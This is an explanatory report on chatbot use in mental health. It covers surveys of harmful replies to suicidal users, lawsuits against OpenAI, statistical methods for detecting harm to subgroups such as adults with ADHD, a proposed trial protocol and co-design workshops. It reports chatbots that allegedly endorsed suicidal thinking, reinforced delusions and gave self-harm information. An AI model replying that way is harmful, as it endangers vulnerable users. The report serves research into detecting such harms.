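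The survey doesn't support the idea that people in more danger get more bad replies because they use chatbots more. How often people used AI, for emotional support or anything else, had almost no correlation with whether they had received such replies (0.07 and −0.09). But the researchers measured frequency, not the length or subject of conversations. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT's safeguards can break down in long conversations, so someone who has one five-hour conversation a month could face more risk than someone who checks in for five minutes every morning.

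Other explanations fit the results too:

- People with suicidal thoughts may raise subjects on which a bad reply is more dangerous. Nobody gets a reply that normalises self-harm in a conversation about a noisy neighbour.
- Harmful replies may have made some people's thoughts worse, which would put them in the higher-risk group.
- Low mood may affect how people remember or interpret replies. If a chatbot says that many people drink when they are lonely, one reader might find that kind and another might feel it excuses the drinking.
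- Younger participants reported more harm-facilitating replies, and the comparison between the groups did not adjust for age.

Low mood can't easily explain everything, because it would probably have reduced the reported benefits as well. To choose between the other explanations, researchers would need to read the conversations and follow people over time. Varadarajan and colleagues instead asked participants once to recall a whole year. They also did not distinguish between chatbots, so a participant who used an old model in January counts the same as one who used a newer model in August.

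The survey also unavoidably leaves out people who died, so it can't show whether a chatbot helped or harmed them. Its respondents got through their worst moments and were later well enough to take a paid survey.

Nagata and colleagues describe a survey of 3,466 American adolescents that gives the finding some support. In the survey, 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. Younger teenagers reported this more often than older ones. These reports are also the users' own interpretations of what the chatbot wrote, with no transcripts to check them against.

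### What should a chatbot reply?

Varadarajan and colleagues asked participants to imagine someone telling a chatbot that part of them wanted to kill themselves, and to rank six possible replies. Participants most favoured acknowledging what the person had said and then giving crisis resources, such as a helpline number. They were divided on immediately connecting the person to a human, which 21.8% ranked first and 24.8% ranked last.

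The researchers also compared how each participant ranked the three replies that gave resources or handed the person over to a human with how they ranked the three that kept talking and asked questions. Participants without suicidal thoughts ranked the first set 1.30 places higher on average. The gap was 0.54 places for those with suicidal thoughts and 0.07 for those with two or more signs of risk. On average, the people at greatest risk therefore had almost no preference between the two sets, which doesn't mean they opposed a handover.

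The reply that people with suicidal thoughts prefer isn't necessarily the safest. A person in immediate danger may need someone to step in even if they don't want it. But if people expect a chatbot to alert others automatically, some who fear being sent to hospital may stop telling it anything. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that OpenAI planned to let users add trusted contacts. Choosing these contacts while calm might make a later message to them less frightening, though the message would still conflict with the wish not to worry anyone.

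### Helplines and friends

In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, chatbots had suggested professional help to 89.1% of participants, and nearly all of them approved of the suggestion. Yet people who received it more often were no more likely to have contacted a professional (odds ratio 1.09, where 1 means no link) or someone they trusted (0.91). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were linked to having contacted a trusted person (2.00).

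A chatbot's suggestion to contact a friend may not be the reason someone did so. A chatbot is more likely to say "Could you ring your sister?" to someone who has already mentioned a sister they get on with. Professional referrals were also so common that few people without one were available for comparison, and most participants already had professional care.

Ajmani and colleagues' participants reported similar experiences. After talking to the AI, 18% talked to a friend or relative, 20% sought professional care and 22% used a coping technique it had suggested. Nobody reported calling a helpline, even when the AI kept recommending one. One person, frustrated that it "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", went to sleep. But only four of the 53 had turned to AI because they were actively suicidal, so many may not have thought a crisis line was meant for them. Helplines do reduce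 immediate risk for people who call, which is a good reason for chatbots to keep giving the number.

Ajmani and colleagues suggest that a chatbot should also prepare people to contact someone. Suppose a nurse comes off a late shift with suicidal thoughts. She would normally phone her brother, but he has a new baby and she doesn't want to wake him. A reply that only lists a helpline doesn't help her reach someone she knows. A better reply would thank her for telling the chatbot, ask whether she is in immediate danger, and give the emergency and crisis line numbers. If she is safe for now but won't call, it could ask who she would least mind hearing from and help her write a message such as "Rough night. Can you ring me when you're up?"

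Her brother might be annoyed, or he might have been awake with the baby anyway, so the chatbot shouldn't promise her one or the other. No trial seems to have tested whether conversations like this prevent suicide attempts or lead more people to get help.

### Lawsuits over suicides

In February 2026, a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The plaintiffs claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thinking and gave people information about self-harm. By December there were 33 cases (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI in October (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

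A newer case is that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His family's lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), allege that he had no history of mental health problems and that philosophical conversations with ChatGPT over about three months convinced him he was bound to suffer. If they are right, a safeguard that looked for a diagnosis would not have protected him. These are one side's claims, and suicide rarely has a single cause.

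Lawsuits and news stories are also a skewed sample. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press reports, found that suicidal thoughts and behaviour were the outcomes journalists reported most often, but journalists rarely hear about cases where a chatbot helped someone stay alive. Bockting, Vasilakos and Figueroa (2026), in *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, call for a public register where patients, relatives and clinicians could report harms, as they already can for medicines. The register would pick up cases that never reach a court, but without a count of the people chatbots helped, it couldn't show whether harm or help is more common.

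## How could a study detect that a chatbot helps most users but harms one group?

A study can detect this if it includes enough people from the group and compares the chatbot's effect on them with its effect on everyone else. The average result can look good while one group gets worse, and a separate result for a small group is usually too uncertain to show harm. Statisticians use the term "effect modification" for a difference in a treatment's effect between groups. They look for it in subgroups of participants defined in advance, for example by diagnosis, severity or age.

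### A worked example

Suppose researchers recruit 2,000 people, 200 of whom have ADHD. They randomly assign half of the people with ADHD and half of the others to use a chatbot for three months, while the rest go without it. The chatbot improves well-being by 0.20 standard deviations in people without ADHD and worsens it by 0.20 in people with ADHD. Because people with ADHD make up only a tenth of the participants, the average effect is a gain of 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.16 standard deviations.

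To judge whether chance could explain a result, researchers calculate z, the result divided by its standard error, which measures how much the result would vary if they repeated the trial. With n people in each arm, the standard error of an effect size is about √(2/n). For the whole trial, n is 1,000 and the standard error is 0.045, so z is 0.16 / 0.045, or about 3.6. A z below −1.96 or above 1.96 corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

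| Comparison | People | Effect | Margin of error | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2,000 | +0.16 | 0.07 to 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.0003 |
| People without ADHD | 1,800 | +0.20 | 0.11 to 0.29 | 4.2 | below 0.0001 |
| People with ADHD | 200 | −0.20 | −0.48 to 0.08 | −1.4 | 0.16 |
| Difference between the two groups | 2,000 | 0.40 | 0.11 to 0.69 | 2.7 | 0.007 |

The researchers would report the top row as a success. The margin of error for people with ADHD runs from substantial harm to a slight benefit. If the researchers looked at that group separately, they might write that the chatbot had "no significant effect", and readers could mistake this for evidence that it was harmless.

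The bottom row gives the result of a test of interaction, which checks whether the chatbot's effect differs between the groups. It shows that the chatbot works less well for people with ADHD, but it doesn't quite prove that the chatbot harms them, because the figures would also fit a chatbot that had no effect on them.

Testing each group separately can also suggest a difference that doesn't exist. If the chatbot helped both groups by exactly 0.20, the result would still be significant for the 1,800 (z of 4.2) but not for the 200 with ADHD (z of 1.4). A careless reader would conclude that the chatbot doesn't work for people with ADHD, when the groups differ only in size. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials*, a methods guide, recommends interaction tests over separate tests partly for this reason.

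Many researchers skip the interaction test. CONSORT, the reporting standard for trials, has recommended one since 2010, along with planning subgroups in advance. Reviews cited in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* found that 13% of trials reported a formal interaction test in 1985, 43% in 1997, 6% in 2000–2003 and 27% in 2005–2006.

### How many people would it take?

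Random variation would make a real trial's results differ from the numbers in the table. Power is the chance that a trial will give a significant result when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. In the example, power is about 95% for the overall benefit, 76% for the difference between the groups and 29% for the harm in the ADHD group alone. About seven in ten such trials would therefore find no significant harm to people with ADHD, even though the chatbot was harming them.

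For 80% power, each arm needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² people, where d is the effect size and 0.84 is the value that corresponds to 80% power. An effect size of 0.20 requires 392 per arm, or 784 people with ADHD in total. If one participant in ten has ADHD, a general trial would need 7,840 people to include that many.

A trial would need about 2,200 people to detect only that the effects differ, because a gap of 0.40 is easier to detect than a harm of 0.20. The gap is 0.40 if the chatbot harms people with ADHD by 0.20 and helps everyone else by 0.20. If it did nothing for people with ADHD and helped everyone else by 0.20, the gap would be 0.20 and the trial would need about 8,700 people.

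The back-pain trial *Do MRI findings identify patients with chronic low back pain* cites a common estimate that detecting a difference between subgroups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size. This holds when the two groups are equal in size, but if one group makes up a tenth of the sample, it takes about eleven times as many.

Chatbot trials have been far smaller than this. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 American adults to chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. Their planned test of whether vulnerable people, such as those who were very lonely or had mental health problems, would report larger effects on their social lives found no significant difference. But only about 90 people used Replika. Even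 if half of them had been vulnerable, the test could have reliably detected only a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations or more. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app for students. The effects did not vary significantly by demographics or initial mental health after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that such results can give "a false sense of consistency", since few trials are large enough to find a difference.

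### Recruiting more people from the group

The simplest remedy is to recruit more people with ADHD than a random sample would include. If 784 of the 2,000 participants had ADHD, the trial would have 80% power to detect the harm to them and still have 94% power to detect the benefit to the other 1,216. Finding them would take more work, since confirming ADHD requires an interview with each person.

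A plain average over this sample would be only about +0.04, because people with ADHD make up 39% of it. To estimate the effect on the general public, the researchers would have to weight each group by its share of the population, which brings the figure back to +0.16.

### Naming the test in advance

Researchers who name the subgroup and the expected direction of the difference before seeing any data can't pick whichever group happened to look interesting. Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, produced a standard checklist, known as ICEMAN, for judging claims about subgroups. For a single trial it has five core questions:

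1. Did the researchers correctly predict the direction of the difference beforehand?
2. Does earlier evidence support it?
3. Does a test of interaction suggest that chance is an unlikely explanation?
4. Did they test only a few subgroups, or allow for the number they tested?
5. If the characteristic is a scale, such as severity, did they avoid cutting it at an arbitrary point?

Whoever applies the checklist then rates the claim from very low credibility (less than a 25% probability that the difference is real) to high (more than 75%). A low p-value doesn't make a claim credible if it fails the other questions. The third question sorts p-values into four bands, divided at 0.05, 0.01 and 0.005, and the 0.007 in the worked example would fall in the second-best. Earlier evidence would give the example's claim little support, because no trial seems to have tested a generative chatbot in adults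 with ADHD.

Schandelmaier and colleagues admit that the thresholds are arbitrary. They also note that researchers very rarely try to replicate subgroup findings, so it is hard to check how often the checklist gives the right answer.

### Pooling trials

Four trials like the one in the example would together include 800 people with ADHD. If the researchers shared each participant's anonymised record, someone could combine the records and run the test that no single trial was large enough for. This works only if every trial records ADHD in a similar way, but the main trials of generative chatbots did not report whether their participants had it.

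Pooling trials can also create a false difference between groups. Suppose one trial recruits students, few of whom have ADHD, and staff phone them every week. The chatbot helps everyone in this trial by 0.30. A second trial recruits mostly from an ADHD clinic, without phone calls, and the chatbot helps everyone by 0.10. If an analyst combines the records without accounting for the trial they came from, people with ADHD seem to benefit less. They benefited as much as everyone else within each trial, but most of them were in the trial without phone calls.

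The solution is to compare people with and without ADHD within each trial, then average those differences across trials. *Nonlinear effects and effect modification at the participant-level in IPD meta-analysis* cites a review of pooled studies published between 2011 and 2014. Of the studies that described their methods well enough to judge, most had not correctly separated within-trial from across-trial comparisons. *Effect Modification Analyses in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analyses* recommends specifying the within-trial comparison and its expected direction in the protocol.

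### Comparing people with themselves

In a within-person trial, each participant spends time both with and without the chatbot, in random order. A woman with ADHD might plan with a chatbot in some fortnights and without it in others, and count the tasks she finishes in each. Because she is compared with herself, differences between her and other people, such as how demanding their jobs are, don't distort the comparison.

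Testing each person both with and without the chatbot can greatly reduce the number of people needed. If people's scores in the two conditions have a correlation of 0.6 (where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same rank), about 157 people with ADHD would give the same power as 784 in an ordinary trial. Repeating each condition several times also helps to show who is harmed. One bad fortnight with the chatbot could be chance, but someone who does worse in all four fortnights with it than in any of the four without it probably has a reason to stop using it.

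*Collective Voice* (2025) describes a study along these lines, in which people recovering from eating disorders used two chatbots for ten days each, with a break in between. Their preferences were mixed, and in interviews many indicated that they did not feel they had to choose only one. Participants rated how helpful each chatbot was for their recovery, but these ratings may differ from how much it helped, because a chatbot that supports restrictive eating could feel helpful to someone with an eating disorder.

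Within-person trials suit effects that start quickly and end when people stop using the chatbot, such as help with starting a task. They are a poor way to study lost skills or dependence, which would carry over into the fortnights without the chatbot and make those fortnights look worse than they should.

### Rare harms and slow harms

If nobody in a trial attempts suicide or becomes psychotic, that may only mean the trial was small. The rule of three is a quick way to work out what such a result can rule out. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, for surgeons who reported operations without complications. If an event happens to none of n people, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, which is 3% for 100 people. At that rate, each person would have a 97% chance of avoiding the event, and the chance that all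 100 did would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%.

The trial that included ChatGPT reported no harm among its 60 ChatGPT users. By the rule of three, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 5%, or higher because many people did not complete the final survey. To rule out a harm that affects one user in 1,000, researchers would need 3,000 users with no case among them. Most trials of a single condition cannot recruit that many, so the rarest harms are more likely to be found through medical records, clinicians' reports or company data.

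Chat logs can help to explain a harm. If people with ADHD did worse with the chatbot than without it, researchers could check their logs to see whether they were talking to it until 2 am, giving up on long answers or asking for the same plan every morning. Some studies ask users to export and donate their conversations, but these donors choose themselves. In the study of delusional conversations, for example, the 19 people had taken part because of harm. Asking everyone in a trial for their logs at the start gives a more representative sample, though people who value their privacy may then refuse to join.

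Software can label users' messages, and people can check the labels. In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025), which followed 299 adults with depression or anxiety for up to 12 months, clinicians checked a language model's analysis of the transcripts. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) combined a trial with an analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use. Most people's conversations were neutral or about tasks, but a small group of heavy users often showed emotional cues, and heavy use was associated with signs of emotional dependence. A trial of ordinary users would include few such people.

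Some harms take months to appear, and early improvements can fade. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long randomised study, people felt better straight after talking to an AI that tried to build a relationship than after talking to one that avoided doing so. This advantage shrank over repeated conversations, and participants' psychological and social health did not improve. If researchers had measured only mood after each chat, they would have reported a benefit.

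Long studies lose participants, however. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, of whom only 439 (37%) answered again about a year later. The researchers adjusted for this by modelling which kinds of people were likely to drop out. Such an adjustment relies on people's first answers, so it can't distinguish someone who left because the chatbot had made them ill from someone with similar first answers who left because they had found a partner.

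### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The largest trial to look for differences between users came from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked American adults to talk to ChatGPT (GPT-4o) for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or on any topic). Every week, participants answered questions about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

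Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. But the trial didn't assign how long they used it, so lonely people may have chosen to use it more. All nine groups used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether it was better or worse than no chatbot.

Fang and colleagues also reported that people who tend to become strongly attached to others were lonelier at the end of the study, and that people who had used companion apps before were more dependent on the chatbot. These findings don't show that either characteristic changed ChatGPT's effect. People who attach strongly might have become lonelier that month anyway, and only a comparison group without a chatbot could show whether they would have.

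Other results do test whether an effect differs between groups, because they compare randomly assigned conditions. Among people who started with higher problematic use, those assigned impersonal topics, such as budgeting or recycling, ended with higher problematic use than those who could choose their topics. By the study's estimates, someone who started at 2, on a scale whose lowest score is 1, would end about 0.23 points higher with impersonal topics than with a free choice, while someone who started at 1 would end at about the same level either way. The average starting score was 1.2, and few people started as high as 2.

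This result is tentative for two reasons. The researchers measured the starting score for problematic use after the first week of chatting, so the assigned conversations may already have changed it. Schandelmaier and colleagues also warn that their checklist may not apply to characteristics measured after random assignment.

The margins of error may also be too narrow. One of the main tables lists 4,896 degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent pieces of information, for only 981 people. This suggests the analysis counted each person five times, once for every survey. In a separate analysis that accounted for repeated surveys, neither voice differed significantly from text on any of the four outcomes.

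The trial can't show anything about ADHD. Its questionnaires covered personality, attachment and difficulty identifying emotions, but not psychiatric diagnoses. If one in ten of the 981 participants had ADHD, each of the nine groups would have included about 11 people with it. There may have been fewer, because the researchers excluded anyone who missed the daily task three days in a row or took more than 72 hours to complete a survey, which people with ADHD may be more likely to do. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 61% were not in the final analysis.

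### Would testing every group produce false alarms?

If researchers test ten subgroups at the 5% level and the chatbot affects everyone equally, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The chance is somewhat lower when the groups overlap, but still high. A false alarm could do damage, for example by leading a company to restrict planning help for people with dyslexia.

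The usual correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so ten tests require a p-value below 0.005. This brings the chance of any false alarm back to about 5%, but the real harm in the worked example, with a p-value of 0.007, would no longer count as significant. So researchers do better to choose one or two groups for good reason and treat the rest as exploratory. *Interaction analysis of subgroup effects in randomized trials* suggests following up evidence of a real difference with a new trial designed around that subgroup.

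### Are diagnoses the right groups?

Many people who say they have ADHD have no formal diagnosis, and many have other conditions as well, which makes harm harder to detect. Suppose a quarter of the people in the example's ADHD group don't have ADHD and benefit from the chatbot like everyone else. The group's average effect shrinks from −0.20 to −0.10, and detecting it takes four times as many people, about 3,100. A structured interview, like the one in the attexis trial, reduces the problem. Researchers can also ask whether people consider themselves to have ADHD, since that is usually all a chatbot would know.

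Overlapping conditions are harder to deal with. If people with ADHD do worse, the cause might be the anxiety that many of them also have. Testing ADHD, anxiety and poor sleep one at a time would give three separate answers for a person who has all three. *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement* instead recommends estimating how each person would do with and without the treatment, using all their relevant characteristics together. That takes a lot of data, and a model with many characteristics can produce false alarms, as testing many subgroups can.

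Symptoms or habits may also predict harm better than a diagnosis. Someone who repeatedly asks a chatbot for reassurance is at risk whether or not a doctor has diagnosed OCD. In the study by Suh and colleagues, people's motives for using AI predicted later problematic use. Age was the only personal characteristic that reliably did so, among several that included mental-health status, loneliness, gender and education. But the study was small and could easily have missed a link with diagnosis.

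The best approach is to record diagnoses and also measure severity and motives. Severity should stay on its full scale, because splitting people into "mild" and "severe" discards information and treats people just above and just below the cutoff as very different. Diagnoses are still useful because a psychiatrist knows which patients have bipolar disorder and can warn them, but doesn't know how they would score on a researcher's questionnaire about motives.

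### Does asking about diagnoses cost too much privacy?

A list of names, diagnoses and private conversations would be dangerous if it leaked, and some people would refuse to join a study that kept one. *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 768 Chinese students read about an imaginary university chatbot. Students whose version clearly stated how the chatbot would handle their information rated its privacy protection much higher (effect size 0.91).

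A reassuring paragraph about privacy can raise trust without making anyone's data safer. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, OpenAI removed identifying details before it passed the conversations to MIT. This protected participants' privacy from the university's researchers but not from the company. In a study of ADHD, the researchers could keep the diagnoses themselves and give each participant a numbered account, so the chatbot company would not receive a list of who has ADHD. A participant could still type "I have ADHD" into a chat, and the consent form should mention this.

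If a study doesn't record which participants have ADHD, a chatbot that helps most of them but harms those with ADHD will look successful overall.

### A protocol for adults with ADHD

The trial below would test whether a general-purpose chatbot helps or harms adults with ADHD, which is what someone with ADHD needs to know. It includes only people with ADHD, so it can't show whether they respond differently from others.

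| Part | Plan |
|---|---|
| Sample | 1,470 adults with ADHD confirmed by structured interview |
| Arms | 490 get a current general-purpose chatbot set up for planning, 490 get a planning workbook, and 490 continue with usual care |
| Main outcome | Work and social functioning after six months |
| Other outcomes | Dated tasks finished, anxiety, sleep, contact with friends, suicidal thoughts, serious events |
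| Duration | Six months of use, two weeks without the chatbot or workbook, and a final survey at 12 months |
| Planned test of effect modification | Whether people with more anxiety at the start benefit less |
| Stopping rule | An independent safety board compares the arms halfway and reviews serious events throughout |

If one person in five drops out, 392 will remain in each arm, which is enough to detect an effect size of 0.20 between any two arms. If people dropped out at the same rate as in the MIT and OpenAI trial, only about 190 would remain in each arm. The researchers should therefore accept late answers, keep surveys short, send reminders and never exclude anyone for missing a day.

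The trial should admit autistic people and people with depression or past suicidal thoughts, whom earlier trials often excluded. People who are currently manic, psychotic or in immediate danger should get care instead.

The usual-care arm shows whether having the chatbot is better than not having it. The workbook arm, which gets the same introduction and reminders, shows whether the chatbot adds anything to ordinary planning advice. Researchers can't realistically stop people in these two arms from using ChatGPT, so they should ask participants every month whether they have. If many have, the trial will underestimate both the benefit and the harm.

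Functioning is a better main outcome than symptoms because people with ADHD mostly want chatbots for practical help. Few studies measure it, but in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026) tracked the functioning of people using the chatbot Ash for four weeks, though without a comparison group. They also note that researchers rarely monitor for harms such as an inflated view of oneself. In the ADHD trial, each person would also list tasks with deadlines, such as a tax return or an expenses claim. They would send a confirmation email or photograph when they finish one, so the measure wouldn't rely on their memory or their opinion of the chatbot.

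The two weeks without the chatbot or workbook would test whether people have lost skills. If the chatbot group did at least as well as the workbook group before the break but finishes fewer tasks during it, the chatbot may have replaced practice. Anyone who expects the break to cause serious trouble could skip it.

Researchers would test anxiety as the only planned modifier of the chatbot's effect, using the full anxiety scale. With 784 people in two arms, they would have 80% power to detect a drop in benefit of 0.20 for each standard deviation of extra anxiety. They could also examine autism, OCD symptoms, sleep and motives, but should label those results exploratory.

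The safety board would check functioning once 196 people in each arm had three-month results. It would stop the chatbot arm if that group were doing worse than usual care by at least two standard errors, about 0.20 at that point. This rule would wrongly stop a chatbot with no effect about one time in 44. It would catch a true harm of 0.20 about half the time, and the full trial would provide another chance to detect it.

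Serious events, such as a suicide attempt, a psychiatric admission or a first manic episode, need a faster response. A clinician would contact anyone who reported suicidal thoughts in a monthly survey, whichever arm they were in. The board would pause the chatbot arm if its serious events outnumbered those in usual care by a margin that chance would produce less than one time in 40, such as six to none or eight to one. It could also pause the arm after a single event if the chat log showed that the chatbot had encouraged it. The trial would not end early for good results, because dependence and lost skills may take longer to appear than the benefits.

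## What can workshops with affected people reveal that surveys and trials miss?

Workshops can bring out benefits and harms that researchers did not think to ask about in a survey or measure in a trial. They can't show how common a harm is or whether a chatbot caused it, so they are most useful before a survey or trial, while researchers can still change the questions or outcome measures.

In an inclusive workshop, people with a condition name the benefits, harms and outcomes that matter to them before the researchers finalize the questionnaire. This is a form of co-design, in which the people who will use a product or take part in a study help design it. In a focus group, the researchers bring the questions, and in a user test they bring a product and watch people use it. A user test of a planning chatbot might show that people with ADHD can easily start a new plan. In a workshop, a woman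 with ADHD might say she no longer opens the chatbot because it opens with a list of eleven plans she never finished.

### Ten people and a draft questionnaire

An Australian team was drafting a survey on social media and anxiety, as a step towards a chatbot that detects anxiety from people's smartphone use. *Co‐Designing a Social Media and Anxiety Survey* (Lawn, Gillespie and colleagues, 2026) describes how ten people who had lived with anxiety and difficulties with social media went through the draft in three two-hour online sessions. A researcher with lived experience of mental health problems led the sessions. The project's academic leads introduced themselves and then left so that participants could speak freely.

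Members objected to the word "tracked", which reminded them of coercive systems. They pointed out that people can be anxious about their work accounts but not their personal ones, so the team added a question about the difference. They also said that social media could help and upset the same person, and asked for answer options such as "both helpful and stressful".

Asking about help and harm separately matters for chatbots too. Suppose a survey asks people to rate ChatGPT's effect on their life from −5 to +5. A man with ADHD who files his expenses on time because of it, but also stays up using it until 2 am, might choose 0. Someone whose life ChatGPT barely affects would also choose 0. Separate questions would distinguish the two.

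Some of the members' advice is harder to put into practice. The draft had a list of diagnoses to choose from, but one member did not identify with any of the diagnoses they had been treated for, so the team decided to let people describe themselves instead. That is more respectful, but it makes it harder to compare people by diagnosis. A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone an open question, then offer an optional list of diagnoses with a sentence explaining why the researchers want to know. Some people will skip the list, so the groups being compared will be smaller.

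Members also found answer options like "more than half the time" ambiguous. Widely used depression and well-being questionnaires have very similar options, and rewording them would make the results hard to compare with earlier studies. It is safer to keep the standard questionnaire and add the members' questions to it.

### What the makers of AI had not considered

Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues interviewed 16 US researchers, designers and engineers who build human-like AI, such as chatbots and robots, for *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025). Twelve had not considered what neurodivergent people need in order to use their products. One had added support for screen readers and another had chosen colours that colour-blind people can distinguish, but neither was sure what a neurodivergent user might need.

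Others guessed at what neurodivergent people need. One suggested "extra persuasive intervention tools" for those who lack motivation, which could make things worse for a person with ADHD who already finds it hard to stop using a chatbot. Another thought text-only chat was "overly robotic", although Rizvi and colleagues cite research suggesting that autistic people often prefer text and plainer, less human-like bots.

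Six of the 16 said their organisation's priorities got in the way of making products more accessible. Sixteen people are too few to represent an industry, and some of them worked on robots or video games. But researchers have often left autistic people out as well. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed studies of robots and autistic people. Most had not involved autistic people in design, and nearly a fifth had not included their perspectives at any stage.

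### What people with depression wanted from Zenny

For *AI Chatbots for Mental Health*, Yoo, Rodriguez and Shi (2025) built a chatbot called Zenny on GPT-4o and used it to interview 17 Americans whom clinicians had diagnosed with depression. These one-to-one sessions of about an hour had a similar aim to workshops. The researchers wanted to learn what people with depression value and use that to work out how a chatbot could harm them.

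Participants tried up to four situations, such as setting small goals or finding a new therapist, and skipped any that seemed irrelevant. They did not have to describe their own worst moments, because the situations came from earlier research in which people with depression had described what helped them. Participants could then ask Zenny a question of their own. Nine did, and three of the questions were about medication.

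The researchers drew five values from the conversations and matched each to possible harms, including these:

| What participants valued | How a chatbot could harm them |
|---|---|
| Information | It gives wrong facts, or advice that ignores their circumstances |
| Emotional support | They rely on it and see less of other people |
| Personalisation | They have to reveal sensitive information to get it |
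| Privacy | It infers more about them than they realise |
| Help in a crisis | They rely on it in an emergency it isn't equipped for |

The researchers had deliberately left crises out of the four situations, but participants brought them up anyway.

The chatbot Zenny suggested staying active to a participant who has fibromyalgia, a condition that causes widespread pain, and can't be as active as they would like. Another participant disliked its suggestions of yoga and stretching, but the advice improved after he told it to ask about his hobbies first. Several others also wanted it to ask questions before giving advice.

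Seven participants had significant privacy concerns, and some disguised what they asked chatbots. They would ask for "depression coping skills" rather than write that they had depression. An analyst counting ChatGPT users who mention having depression would miss these people, and a chatbot that adapts only to stated diagnoses wouldn't adapt to them.

Zenny ran on a model that OpenAI has since replaced, but people still complain about the questions chatbots don't ask. *Co-Designing AI For Mental Health Support With Young Adults of Color (YOC)* (Jeon, Bunyi and colleagues, 2026) reports on a two-day workshop held on the US West Coast in summer 2026 with 13 Asian, Black and Hispanic people aged 18 to 24. One, an international student, told ChatGPT about burnout and her sense of duty to parents who had made sacrifices for her, and it recommended self-care. She thought it was excellent at comforting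 people but felt it had treated a family and cultural matter as her individual problem. She would have given ChatGPT a high score on a survey that asked only whether it was comforting.

### A crisis alarm that went off too easily

A team in Hong Kong used both a survey and co-design, so the results of the two methods can be compared. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, Lo, Yu and colleagues (2026) first surveyed 511 young people at psychiatric outpatient clinics. Two thirds reported using general-purpose chatbots for emotional concerns. Only 65 answered an open question about what stopped them from sharing emotional difficulties with others, and their answers averaged about 13 words. The most common themes were privacy (22 people), fear of judgement (16) and not wanting to burden others (8).

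The team then worked with ten adults with depression and eight clinicians on a Cantonese chatbot called CARES-MDD. The adults helped set its priorities at a workshop and tried it over several supervised sessions. They reported problems that had not come up in the survey. Typing was tiring, and the chatbot sometimes lost details they had given early on. A screen of crisis hotlines also interrupted them when they used a common Cantonese exclamation that means roughly "oh no" but contains the word for death.

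Researchers running a trial could easily misread that last problem. Their records would show that the alarm went off when someone typed a word on the danger list, and they might count this as the safety feature working, because only the user knows that she had just spilt her tea.

The workshop participants also wanted clinicians to be able to check their conversations, as long as users could go by pseudonyms. Survey respondents had asked for complete confidentiality, so a developer relying only on the survey might have left clinicians out. But the survey respondents were about 15 on average and the workshop participants about 23, and Lo and colleagues say that adults' feedback can't establish whether the chatbot suits minors.

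### An assistant for people with ADHD

*Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity* (Deshmukh, 2025) describes a design for an assistant based on a survey of about 25 people with ADHD, some self-diagnosed. They worked in technology, software and engineering. Many found calendars, to-do lists and timers either limiting or too passive. They wanted quiet check-ins that responded to what they were doing, and a weekly summary of their habits.

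The proposed assistant would detect when someone keeps switching browser tabs or stops typing, and respond with a spoken nudge. It could also imitate "body doubling", which means working alongside another person because their presence makes it easier to keep going. All monitoring would stay on the user's own computer so that an employer couldn't see it.

A software professional with ADHD who co-wrote the paper helped turn the survey answers into features, such as voice instead of text. That experience is valuable, but it is one person's. A workshop would have given the respondents a chance to object. Someone in an open-plan office might have said that her colleagues would overhear a talking assistant and learn that she had lost focus. The design also offers little to nurses or warehouse workers with ADHD, who don't spend the day at a computer.

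### Planning a workshop for adults with ADHD

The researchers behind the ADHD trial proposed earlier could check their plans with six groups of six people who have ADHD. Each group would meet online or in person for 90 minutes, then for an hour a month later. People talk more easily about mental health in small groups. The workshops on social media and well-being for *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) had only two to four people at a time.

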